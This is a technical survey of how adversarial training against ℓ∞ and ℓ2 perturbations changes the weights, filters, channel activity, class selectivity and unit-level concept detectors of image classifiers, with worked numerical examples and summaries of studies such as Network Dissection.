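Suppose the image is (1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05), so that three pixels point only faintly to the right class, and let ε = 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ attack, a unit of weight on the bright pixel adds 1 to the margin and the attack subtracts 0.1. A unit of weight on a faint pixel adds only 0.05 and the attack still subtracts 0.1, so it is better to ignore the faint pixels. Under the ℓ2 attack, a little weight on a faint pixel hardly changes the Euclidean length of w, so it adds more to the margin than the attack removes. The weights (1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) keep a margin of 0.893 under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.907 under the ℓ2 attack,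 whereas (1, 0, 0, 0) keeps 0.900 under both. A pixel is therefore worth weighting under the ℓ∞ attack only if its value exceeds ε, while the ℓ2 attack sets no such threshold.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built a model of data in which this threshold is decisive. Each input has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn at random from a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean shifted slightly from zero toward the correct label.

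Suppose there are 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.3. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 62% of the time. The average of all 100 also has a mean of 0.3, but its standard deviation is only 0.1, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. On clean data, the best policy is therefore to spread the weight over the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

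An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.6 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3, after which their average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.4 at worst and keeps its sign, so a classifier using only this feature still scores 95%. The weak features therefore meet the exact definition of non-robust features.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the trade-off in this model, even with unlimited data. A classifier's accuracy under attack is at most 19 times its error rate on clean data, so one with 99% clean accuracy gets at most 19% under attack.

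They also worked out what training would produce for a linear support vector machine, trained with weight decay and a loss that penalises margins below 1. The theorem needs slightly stronger weak features, with a mean of at least 0.4 if there are 100. Standard training then gives more than 99% accuracy on clean data and less than 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of twice the mean. Adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

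Standard training gives all the weak features equal weights. If two of them had different weights, swapping those weights would produce an equally good classifier, because the features are statistically identical. Averaging the weights of the two classifiers would then produce one that fits the data at least as well and has a smaller Euclidean length, so the original couldn't have been optimal. In adversarial training, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.4 to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts 0.8. The weight also adds noise. Setting the weight on any weak feature to zero therefore lowers the loss.

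In this model, the standard classifier is the diffuse one. The effective number of input features is 100 for the simple averaging classifier and 1 for the robust classifier. The claim about diffuse features would suggest the opposite, although that claim is about hidden units and the features here are inputs.

The result also depends on the attack norm. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide its budget among the 100 weak features (with mean 0.3), so their average would still be right 99.2% of the time at a budget of 0.6 and 97.7% of the time at a budget of 1. The strong feature stays at 95% for any budget below 1, and at 1 the attacker could cancel it completely. The average is therefore more accurate at every budget up to 1, so an ℓ2 attack gives the classifier no reason to drop its weak features.

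Tsipras and colleagues checked the idea on real images with a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST. They measured each pixel's strength by its correlation with the label. The standard classifier put weight even on very weakly correlated pixels, some of which may have correlated with the label only by chance in the training set. The robust classifier, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, put no weight on pixels below a certain correlation.

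They then trained a standard classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. This is good evidence that, at least in the linear case, dropping weak pixels accounts for much of the robustness.

The model has only one strong feature, though, so its robust solution is more concentrated than robust solutions have to be. If it had fifty features of that strength, all would clear the threshold, and a robust classifier could use them all. ℓ∞ training removes weak features, and the concentration of the result depends on how many strong features the data contain.

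### How weak weights shrink during training

Chalasani and colleagues proved a related result about the training process itself, for classifiers with a single layer. They assume that the loss is a convex function g that rises as the margin falls, as the usual losses for such classifiers do. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the loss becomes

$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,(w\cdot x)\big)$$

The strength a_i of a feature is the average of y·x_i, after shifting the feature so that its means for the two classes are equally far from zero on opposite sides. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features have a strength of 0.3 and the strong one has a strength of 0.9, because its y·x_i is 1 in 95% of cases and -1 in the other 5%.

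The theorem concerns a group S of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known. If at least one of their weights is not zero, then on average a single training step changes the size of the weights by

$$\overline{\Delta}_S\le\overline{g'}\,(a_S-\varepsilon)$$

Δ and a are both averages over the group, with larger weights counting for more. A feature's strength counts as negative if its weight has the wrong sign. The factor in front is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative.

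If the budget exceeds the group's average strength, the right-hand side is negative and the weights shrink. With ε = 0.6, the weights of the weak features shrink at a rate of at least 0.3 times the slope, while the weight of the strong feature can grow at a rate of up to 0.3 times the slope. In standard training, ε is 0 and all these weights can grow. Weights with the wrong sign shrink even in standard training, but an attack makes them shrink faster.

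When the right-hand side is positive, the weights can grow, but growth is guaranteed only if they are very small. If all the weights in a group are exactly zero, the expected step moves each of them in the direction of its feature, however weak the feature is. Training in small random steps would therefore leave weak weights fluctuating near zero instead of settling at exactly zero. The slope of the loss also tends to fall as the classifier improves, so the pressure on weak weights is strongest early in training, whereas the pressure from an ordinary ℓ1 penalty stays constant.

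The theorem describes one step, not the final weights, which Chalasani and colleagues considered too hard to analyse. The independence condition is also hard to meet for images, because neighbouring pixels are correlated even within a class. Only large groups of pixels are likely to satisfy it, and the theorem then gives only an average over the group. Their version for more than two classes covers one feature at a time and needs further assumptions about the data.

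Chalasani and colleagues showed that in a single-layer model the integrated gradient for pixel i is proportional to w_i(x_i − u_i), where u is the baseline image, so sparse weights give sparse saliency maps. They also found that the loss under an ℓ∞ attack exactly equals the clean loss plus a penalty. The penalty is based on the integrated gradients of the loss from the original image to the perturbed one, and equals the largest sum of their absolute values that any perturbation within the budget can produce. In these simple models, adversarial training is therefore the same as training with a penalty on a kind of saliency map.

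### The final weights in linear regression

Ribeiro and colleagues were able to characterise the final weights, but for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Adversarial training then minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-x_i\cdot w|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

This resembles two much older methods, the Lasso and ridge regression. The Lasso adds a multiple of the weights' ℓ1 norm to the squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm instead, which makes all the weights smaller but usually leaves them nonzero.

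Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods by predicting the progress of diabetes in 442 patients from ten variables such as age and blood pressure. As they raised the budget, the weights from ℓ∞ training almost matched those of the Lasso, dropping to zero one after another. The weights from ℓ2 training behaved much like those of ridge regression. The main difference was that a large enough budget set all of them to zero, which ridge regression never does. The correspondence is exact under some conditions on the data and the size of the weights, and approximate when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

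When there are more weights than data points, as there usually are in neural networks, many different weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that, for any budget below a certain threshold, adversarial training produces the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm.

For example, with a single data point whose input is (1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) and whose target is 1, ℓ∞ training gives the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), and ℓ2 training gives about (0.993, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050). Both solutions are the same for every budget up to about 1. Above that, the attacker can erase the whole input, and all the weights jump to zero. In a larger simulation with 60 data points and 200 features, the training error also fell abruptly to zero as the budget dropped below the threshold.

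The Lasso and ridge regression reach a perfect fit only in the limit as their penalties go to zero. In adversarially trained regression, by contrast, a very small ℓ∞ budget is enough to select sparse weights, and raising the budget makes no difference until it reaches a threshold.

### Gradients instead of weights

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but it does have a gradient. For a small budget, the loss L changes almost linearly around the image, so the argument for linear classifiers gives

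$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_*$$

Training against an ℓ∞ attack thus penalises the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, and training against an ℓ2 attack penalises its ℓ2 norm. This is only an approximation at a single image, and it does not show what a trained network will look like. Lunk and colleagues proved a result about trained networks with two classes and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which set negative sums to zero.

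Their objective has three parts: the average loss on clean data, weight decay with strength λ, and ε times a term they call the nonlocal total variation. This term is the furthest that a perturbation within the budget ε can push the network's output in the wrong direction, divided by ε and averaged over the training images. As ε shrinks, the term approaches the average dual norm of the output's gradient.

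In Theorem 1, the number of training images and hidden neurons grows without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. The trained networks (or at least a subsequence of them) then converge to a function f that has the lowest possible expected loss. If several functions tie for the lowest loss, f is one that minimises

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,\rho(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral is the total variation, which is the gradient's dual norm averaged over the data with density ρ. The other term is the Barron semi-norm, which measures complexity as the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of any width with one hidden layer that compute f. The constant α is the limit of λ/ε.

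For a linear function and ℓ∞ attacks, the expression becomes ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. With α = 1, it is 2 for the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and 1.5 for (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The total variation term, ‖w‖₁, is the same for both, but the complexity term, α‖w‖₂, is smaller for the spread-out weights. So even in this theory, ℓ∞ training doesn't favour sparse gradients when the pixels are interchangeable.

Lunk and colleagues illustrated the theorem with points in a square. In a smaller square in the middle, the labels were assigned by coin flip, so the data only determined that the boundary between the classes had to connect two opposite corners. Standard training produced a very wiggly boundary. With ℓ∞ attacks, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero component. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary ran roughly along the diagonal.

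The norms explain the difference. If the inner square has sides of length 1, the diagonal is 1.41 long and a right-angled route is 2 long. The ℓ2 version of the total variation measures a sharp boundary by its ordinary length, so the diagonal has the lower value. The ℓ1 version adds up horizontal and vertical distances, so both routes have a value of 2. ℓ∞ training therefore adds no extra penalty for a boundary parallel to the axes, whereas ℓ2 training discourages it.

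The theorem has several limits as an explanation of real robust networks:

- It covers one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to deep residual networks but have not proved this.
- The budget must vanish. One permitted schedule sets ε to n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a thousand images and 0.01 for a million. In practice people choose a budget such as 8/255 and keep it whatever the size of the dataset.
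- Weight decay must stay comparable to the budget. Lunk and colleagues kept it fixed in their own CIFAR-10 experiments while they varied the budget.
- The objective differs from standard adversarial training, except for special loss functions. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the two methods gave similar results in their experiments.

The vanishing budget matters most, because it removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the limit, the theorem only selects among functions that are already as accurate as possible on clean data. The robust classifier in the model of Tsipras and colleagues isn't one of these, because dropping the weak features lowers its accuracy by nearly five percentage points. Robust networks also lose clean accuracy, so their sparser gradients may come more from this trade-off than from a choice between equally accurate functions.

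With absolute error as the loss, functions can tie for the lowest expected loss where the two classes are equally likely, and the regulariser breaks the tie. Cross-entropy is strictly convex, so at most one function can have the lowest expected loss, and there is no tie for the regulariser to break in the limit. The experiments with the square used cross-entropy and still showed the predicted boundaries, which suggests that the effect also occurs with finite data, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

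### What carries over to deep convolutional networks

The penalty on the input gradient also applies, at least approximately, to deep networks. It requires only that the loss be close to linear within the attack budget, however many layers the network has, though this becomes less certain as the budget grows. It fits the Hoyer measurements in deep networks and helps explain why an ℓ1 penalty on the weights did so little for their saliency maps, since the ℓ1 penalty acts on each layer's weights rather than on the gradient that all the layers produce together.

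The conclusion about sparse weights does not carry over to networks with a hidden layer. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the simplest such network, which passes the input through a fixed linear map S and then applies weights w. The attacker still perturbs the original input, so the penalty applies to the dual norm of Sᵀw, the combined weights that the two steps give the inputs, and not to w itself. Very different hidden layers can produce the same combined weights and therefore receive the same penalty.

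A hidden layer of ReLU neurons is easy to make diffuse without increasing the loss. For example, a hidden neuron that takes input only from pixel 1, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, can be replaced with four copies whose incoming and outgoing weights are all 0.5. Each copy contributes a quarter of the original output, so the network computes the same function. Its saliency maps and its loss under every attack are therefore unchanged.

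The weight decay penalty is also the same for both networks. Half the sum of the squared weights is 1 for the single neuron and for the four copies, as it is for a hundred copies with weights of 0.1. So neither the total variation nor the complexity term in the theorem of Lunk and colleagues is lower for one hidden unit than for a hundred. If adversarial training does change how many units carry a feature, the cause must be something else, such as the network's limited capacity or the way gradient descent finds its solution.

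In a convolutional network, the linear argument applies most directly to the first layer, because its filters read the pixels. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change a filter's output before the ReLU by up to ε times the filter's ℓ1 norm. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours has 27 weights. If they are all the same size, the attacker can change the output about five times as much as if the filter had the same ℓ2 norm but only one non-zero weight. Training against this attack therefore somewhat favours sparse first-layer filters, and one robust MNIST network developed very sparse ones. But later layers can also cancel the disturbance, so the first-layer filters don't have to be sparse.

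This argument does not hold in the later layers. An ℓ∞ attacker can push each pixel up or down independently, but the units of a hidden layer all respond to the same pixels. Raising one unit may unavoidably change others, so the attacker often can't push every unit in its most damaging direction at once. The attacker's effect on a weighted sum of many hidden units therefore need not grow with the ℓ1 norm of the weights. If a perturbation that raises some units lowers others, a later layer can even become more robust by averaging over many of them.

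## How many filters and channels a robust network uses

In theory, training against ℓ∞ attacks should favour sparse filters in the first layer of a convolutional network, but the theory implies little about later layers. Measurements of trained networks broadly fit this. A small robust network for handwritten digits left most of its first-layer filters unused, while large robust networks for photographs had fewer unused filters than standard networks. The evidence on how many channels are active is more mixed. One test on ImageNet suggests that each class depends on more units after adversarial training.

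### Three filters out of 32

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of one standard MNIST network and two robust ones that differed only in their random starting weights. Each robust network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of those three had a single non-zero weight, so it only rescaled the image. The constant term and the ReLU that follow turn a pixel of brightness x into ReLU(αx − β), which is zero unless the pixel is bright enough.

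Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. With the budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but the filter's output stays at zero. The output also stays at zero for every other pixel darker than 0.2. White pixels are less protected, since lowering one from 1 to 0.7 cuts the output from 0.5 to 0.2. But most of an MNIST image is black, so most of the perturbation has no effect.

The second layer was also relatively sparse, and only the weights connected to the three active channels mattered. Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD attacks fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so thresholding filters are not enough to make a network robust.

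Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained the same network design separately against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Many first-layer filters of the ℓ∞-trained network had only one non-zero weight, while the other two networks had no such filters. This would be expected from the dual norms, since only training against the ℓ∞ attack favors reducing a filter's weak weights to zero.

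Thresholding makes the gradient exactly zero below the threshold, so an attack that follows gradients gets no direction from those pixels. The ℓ∞-trained network of Maini and colleagues classified 68.8% of images correctly under an ℓ2 version of PGD, but only 18.2% under a gradient-free attack that uses only the network's decisions. A plain gradient map of such a network would also be blank wherever the image is dark, even if a larger change there would alter the prediction. Maini and colleagues caution, though, that the number of thresholding filters is not consistently related to how well a network withstands gradient-free attacks.

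### Filters in 71 public networks

*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cited the paper with these MNIST filters as part of its evidence that adversarial training makes weights sparser. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) found the opposite in much larger networks.

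Gavrikov and Keuper downloaded 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks under a fixed set of attacks. The networks covered 13 architectures and three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a standard network of each architecture. Their own ImageNet networks performed poorly, so they used public ones instead.

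The analysis covered only filters of 3 by 3 weights, the most common size. Each connection between two channels counted as a separate filter, so a first-layer unit that reads three colour channels has three filters, which together form its filterbank. By this count, the robust networks contained about 616 million filters.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared the networks on three properties. One is sparsity, the share of a layer's filters that are practically switched off, meaning that all nine weights are at most 1% of the layer's largest weight in size. A filter with one large weight and eight zeros does not count, so this measure is quite different from the sparsity of the individual MNIST filters.

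Diversity concerns the patterns in the remaining filters. Principal component analysis finds nine basic patterns from which all the layer's filters can be mixed, and calculates the share a_i of the variation that each pattern accounts for. The measure, called variance entropy, is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{9} a_i\log_{10} a_i$$

H is 0 if every filter varies along the same pattern and 0.954 if all nine patterns matter equally, as in a layer of random weights. Raising 10 to the power H gives an effective number of patterns between 1 and 9. For example, if one pattern accounts for 67% of the variation and the other eight share the rest equally, H is 0.57 and the effective number is 3.7.

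Orthogonality measures redundancy between units. It is 1 minus the average absolute cosine of the angle between two units' filterbanks. The score is 0 for two units whose filterbanks are identical or rescaled copies of each other, and 1 for two whose filterbanks are at right angles.

Robust networks had lower and less variable sparsity than standard ones. Their filters were more diverse, especially in deeper layers, where diversity in standard networks began to fall earlier and fell further. Orthogonality in robust networks rose almost steadily with depth until the last tenth of the network, whereas in standard networks it eventually began to fall. Across all filters, the nine basic patterns were nearly the same in both kinds of network, but robust networks used them more evenly. In standard networks, a single pattern accounted for 67% of the variation in the filters.

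The size of the difference depended heavily on the dataset. Gavrikov and Keuper compared the mixtures of basic patterns in robust and standard networks using a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.01 on ImageNet, where the filters were almost indistinguishable by this measure. For comparison, two bell curves of equal width have a divergence of 0.55 (using natural logarithms) when their centres are 0.74 standard deviations apart, and 0.01 when they are 0.1 standard deviations apart.

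On the CIFAR datasets, the differences were largest in the first layer and in the last fifth of the network. The first layer stood out sharply from those just after it. Standard networks had the usual variety of filters there, but almost all the robust networks had many filters that only took a weighted sum of the colour channels at a single position. Followed by a ReLU, these filters act as thresholds, much like the MNIST filters. Plots of the first layer's activations for a photograph of a cat showed that they removed the perturbation from parts of the image, such as the cat or the background. In the deepest layers, the robust filters had more varied structure than the standard ones, most of which resembled a simple blur.

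### Dataset, depth or capacity

Network depth explains part of the apparent conflict between the MNIST and CIFAR results. The MNIST inspection concentrated on the first layer, and robust CIFAR networks also have thresholding filters there. But the first layer holds a tiny share of a deep network's filters, so it hardly affects the totals.

The dataset is probably another part of the explanation. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so three thresholded copies preserve almost everything a classifier needs, and the other 29 filters become dispensable. Thresholding a CIFAR photograph would destroy much of its shading and colour. The perturbation budget is also almost ten times as large for MNIST (0.3) as for CIFAR (8/255), so training pushes the network much harder to discard faint differences in brightness.

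Gavrikov and Keuper favour an explanation based on capacity. A large network has more filters than it needs for standard training on CIFAR-10, and many of them degenerate. Adversarial training is a harder task, so the network uses more of its filters. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could learn a task with standard training but not with PGD training, which fits this explanation. So does the small difference between standard and robust networks on ImageNet, where the standard task is already demanding and the networks had only 2 million filters on average, compared with 9 million on the CIFAR datasets.

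However, the ImageNet comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of the dataset, because the networks were smaller, the images more complex and the budget lower. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better comparison because they have equally many training images and the networks were about the same size. The divergence was 0.55 on CIFAR-10 and 0.16 on CIFAR-100, which suggests that it depends on how difficult the task is relative to the size of the network. But the CIFAR-100 networks were also much less robust, with an average accuracy of 29.0% under attack compared with 56.7% on CIFAR-10, and less robust networks may have changed less. Training one architecture at several widths on one dataset, with and without attacks, would be a cleaner test. If spare capacity is the cause, the difference in sparsity should shrink as the networks get narrower.

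Some of the leaderboard networks were trained on extra images, unlike the standard networks that Gavrikov and Keuper trained. Since harder datasets reduced sparsity even under standard training, extra data might do so too. Leaderboard entries also vary in weight decay and training time, which affect how many weights end up near zero. The lower sparsity of these networks, all from 2022 or earlier, is well documented, but the attacks during training may not be the only cause.

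Well-used filters do not make a network robust. The standard ImageNet networks had few idle filters and high diversity, but they were still vulnerable.

### How evenly the channels fire

A filter with large weights can belong to a channel that is rarely active, so weights alone don't show how many channels a network uses on a given image. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained standard and robust versions of ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They averaged each of the 512 channels before the final layer over all positions in the image, and counted a channel as active if its average exceeded a threshold, such as 1% of the largest value among the channels. Then they counted how often each channel was active for images of a single class.

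In the standard ResNet-18, clean images activated some channels often and others rarely. Adversarial examples activated the channels more evenly, because they often activated channels that were rarely active on clean images and suppressed some of the usual ones. They also made the activations larger overall. In the robust network, clean images and adversarial examples activated the channels about equally often, and their activations were closer in size. But adversarial examples still activated some channels that contribute little to the correct class, roughly the last 150 of the 512 when ranked by how often clean images activated them.

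*CIFS* (2021) reports a similar pattern after sorting channels by their weights in the final layer. On attacked images, adversarial training strengthened the channels that count towards the correct class and weakened those that count against it, though the second group was still over-activated. In classes that the network defended well, such as automobiles, the most active channels usually also had the largest weights.

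These results mainly compare attacked images with clean ones, and only indirectly compare robust networks with standard ones. They suggest that diffuse activity in the last layers is a symptom of a successful attack, and that adversarial training partly prevents it. Bai and colleagues added a small classifier that learns how important each channel is to each class and scales the channels accordingly. They report that suppressing unimportant channels this way made several kinds of adversarial training more effective. If so, robustness does not depend on many weakly relevant channels being active at once.

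An even pattern across a whole class also doesn't mean that each image activates many channels. If 500 channels are each active on a tenth of the images, an average image activates 50 of them. If 50 channels are active on every image and the rest never are, each image still activates 50. The first pattern looks far more diffuse, but a person studying one image would have the same number of channels to examine, on average. Comparing two networks therefore requires the average number of channels active per image, which is the sum of all the channels' frequencies.

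### Class selectivity and dead units

Leavitt and Morcos asked how strongly each unit favours one class. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class, μ_max, with its average for all the other classes, μ_−max:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{max}-\mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max}+\mu_{-max}}$$

A unit whose activation averages 0.9 on pictures of buses and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.8, while a unit that is equally active for every class has an index of 0. If most units score low, the network must combine many units to distinguish the classes, so low selectivity is a kind of diffuseness.

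They measured selectivity and also controlled it, by adding a term to the training loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index. They trained ResNets this way on Tiny ImageNet or CIFAR-10, then tested them on two kinds of altered image. Average-case perturbations are ordinary corruptions such as noise or a change of brightness, and worst-case perturbations are adversarial attacks.

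Diffuse networks were more robust to ordinary corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity raised ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains for all 15 types of corruption. But more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks once the perturbation was large enough to outweigh their lower clean accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to how consistently an attacker can disturb the units. In a selective network, sensitivity to the pixels varies more between units, and each unit's sensitivity varies more from image to image, so fewer units may be easy to push on any one image. Random corruption isn't aimed at the sensitive units, and spreading the information across more units may help to average it out.

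PGD training, in turn, raised the average selectivity of the units, and training with more attack steps raised it further. It also made some units inactive for every image, and the number of these dead units grew with the number of attack steps. A dead unit has a selectivity index of 0, so the increase in selectivity was clear only after Leavitt and Morcos excluded the dead units.

Having fewer live units, each more closely tied to one class, is nearly the opposite of what the claim about diffuse features predicts. It is still compatible with the lower filter sparsity that Gavrikov and Keuper found. A unit is dead after the ReLU if its weighted sum is always negative, even if all its weights are large, and their measure wouldn't detect this.

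The attack in this training was weaker than its budget suggests. The budget was 16/255, but each step changed a pixel value by only 0.0001. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attack starting from the original image would need more than 600 steps to reach the limit, and 40 steps would change a value by at most 0.004, or about 1/255. The results therefore probably describe mildly robust networks. Selectivity for classes also differs from selectivity for concepts. A unit that detects fur is easy to understand, but it has a low class selectivity index because it responds to many kinds of animal.

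### Ten units per class

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, came closest to measuring how many units a decision needs. The final layer of a ResNet-50 computes each class score as a weighted sum of 2,048 units. They kept those units fixed and fitted a new final layer with the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties and sets many weights to zero. They then chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, about 20 units per class were enough for an accurate layer.

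They did this for standard and robust networks, then tested each layer using either only the ten units with the largest weights for each class or only the remaining units. The table gives the accuracies in percent. Places-10 is a dataset of scenes in ten classes, so guessing would give 10%.

| Network | Final layer | All units | Top ten only | Without top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
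| ImageNet, robust | Dense | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet, standard | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | Sparse | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Places-10, standard | Sparse | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Places-10, robust | Sparse | 77.8 | 76.6 | 40.2 |

With the sparse layer on ImageNet, restricting each class to ten units lowered the standard network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and the robust network's by 14.2. With the dense layer, the standard network kept 79% of its accuracy and the robust one only 47%. On Places-10, ten units were nearly enough for both networks to keep their full accuracy. Without those units, the standard network did no better than chance, but the robust one still reached 40.2%, so its remaining units must have carried a good deal of information about the class.

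This is the best evidence here that robust networks are more diffuse, at least in how many units contribute to each class, but it has some weaknesses. Wong and colleagues chose the sparse layers by accuracy, so the robust network's layer may have used more units per class to begin with. A layer fitted from the start with ten units per class might also lose less than one cut down to ten afterwards. The robust ImageNet network was 13 points less accurate than the standard one, and low accuracy by itself might make a network depend on more units. An underfitted standard network, like the one Zhang and Zhu used as a control for saliency maps, would test this. The result also may not hold for ℓ∞ training, because the robust ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues visualised had a budget of 3, evidently in the ℓ2 norm.

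Using fewer units per class made the decisions easier for people to follow. Wong and colleagues showed annotators visualisations and weights for five units that a network used for an unnamed class, then asked which of three images the network would rate highest for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse final layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. However, Wong and colleagues used robust networks for the visualisations in the main paper, because visualisations of standard networks are often hard to interpret. A robust network might therefore need more units per class, with each unit easier to interpret.

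### More units or more spread-out concepts

A class involves more than one concept. For the class "quill", the sparse layer of a robust network drew on units that seemed to detect a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. If a robust network needs twenty units for a class and a standard one needs ten, the robust network may spread the same ten concepts over twice as many units, or it may detect twenty concepts with one unit each. The concepts are more diffuse only in the first case.

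Counting the filters or channels in use leaves the same ambiguity. Here are three imaginary layers in which every concept is divided equally among its units:

| Layer | Concepts | Units in use | Units per concept | Concepts per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Layers A and B use the same number of units, but concepts are spread out only in A. Layer C uses the fewest units, yet its concepts are as spread out as those in A. It is the hardest layer to interpret one unit at a time because both of its units are polysemantic.

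Gavrikov and Keuper found that orthogonality was higher in the robust networks, so duplication of concepts is unlikely to explain why more filters were in use. If a robust network copied each concept into several units, those units would have nearly parallel filterbanks and orthogonality would fall. A concept could still be spread over units with very different filters, each of which detects it in a different context or mixes it with other concepts.

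To tell these cases apart, researchers have to start from concepts and measure how many units each one needs. They can compare a standard and a robust network of the same architecture, using images labelled for concepts such as fur or wheels. For each concept, they fit a linear classifier on the activations of one layer, first with all the units and then with only the best k, and find the smallest k that gives nearly the same accuracy. If adversarial training spreads each concept over more units, k should be higher in the robust network for most concepts. If it makes the network represent more concepts, k should stay about the same while more concepts become detectable. Counting the features found by a sparse autoencoder can help estimate the number of concepts but does not provide k.

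Duplicates need a separate test, since four identical units would give k = 1. This test removes the most informative units one at a time, refitting the classifier after each removal, and counts how many must be removed before the network loses the concept, which would be four in this example. k is more useful for interpreting the network because it is the number of units a person would have to examine, while the number of removals is more useful for deleting a concept.

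## Which concepts single units detect after adversarial training

Researchers have more often asked which concept, if any, each unit detects than which units detect a given concept. In the main study of this kind, robust networks trained on ImageNet had fewer object detectors than standard networks, and more colour and texture detectors. Their units also responded to slightly fewer kinds of input. A second group found a similar increase in texture detectors but little or no loss of object detectors.

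### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Both groups used a method called Network Dissection. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, explain it in detail. It relies on Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, which range from colours and textures to materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to marked regions of an image. For each unit, the method goes like this:

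1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled by the area that is either marked or labelled.
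5. Give the unit the concept with the highest result, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

The result of step 4 is the intersection over union (IoU). For unit k and concept c it is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where M is the marked region in image x and L is the labelled one. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 1,000 pixels, the dogs in the dataset cover 5,000, and 600 pixels belong to both. The union is 5,400 pixels and the IoU is 0.11, so the unit counts as a dog detector, although it misses 88% of the dogs' area and 40% of what it marks isn't dog.

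The cut-off has to be low because each unit marks so few pixels. Even a unit that responds only to one colour cannot pass it if that colour covers more than about an eighth of all pixels. The number of detectors therefore depends on the settings, but Zhou and colleagues found that changing the cut-off did not change how networks ranked.

In standard networks, the concepts that units detect change with depth. *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method, reports that colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, an early network, and that more object and part detectors appear in the fifth and last convolutional layer.

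### What the labels miss

Suppose that thirty units each mark a different 3% of the dogs' area and nothing else. Together they cover 90% of the dogs, but each has an IoU of only 0.03, so none gets the label "dog". Real concepts are often spread out in this way. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) described each concept by a combination of filters. They found that most concepts needed several filters and that many filters helped to encode several concepts. One version of their method allows only a few filters per concept, and *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) gives their recommended number for objects as 16. A robust network with fewer dog detectors may have stopped representing dogs, or it may represent them with more units that each match the label less well.

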